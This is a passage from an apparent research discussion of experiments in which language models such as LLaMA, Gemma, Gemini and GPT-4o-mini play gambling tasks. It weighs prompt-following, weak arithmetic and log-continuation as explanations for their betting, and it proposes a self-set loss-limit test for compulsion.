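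The investment task also suggests that the models were obeying the prompt. Its riskiest and safest gambles have the same expected loss, but the goal prompt made the models choose the riskiest one more often. In the version for LLaMA and Gemma, a winning $10 bet earns a profit of $80 on the riskiest gamble and $8 on the safest. A player who has $66 and wants $100 could reach it with one win on the riskiest gamble but would need at least five on the safest. Taking more risk is therefore a sensible way to pursue a target, even if setting the target was a bad idea.

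Poor arithmetic probably explains some of the betting too. GPT-4o-mini barely distinguished good single gambles from bad ones, and Gemini and Gemma almost stopped going bankrupt when the rationality instruction included the answer. LLaMA often kept betting even then, so poor arithmetic can't be the only reason for its betting.

The log explanation is less convincing for LLaMA. When it could choose each bet, it nearly always bet again after its first loss. About 70% of first losses happen in the first round, when the log contains only one bet and so hardly any pattern to continue. A longer log could still have more influence later in a game.

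If a model passed all three tests, the best remaining evidence of compulsion would be a failure to keep to its own plan. Before play, an experimenter could ask the model to set a limit on its losses and explain why, then repeat its answer in every prompt. Suppose the model sets a limit of $20, loses $20, correctly says that another bet would lose money on average, and says that it still wants to stop, but then bets again. That would resemble a failed attempt to stop much more closely than a raised target does. The experimenter would then have to repeat the test with different characters, because gamblers in stories often break their limits and the model could be imitating those stories.
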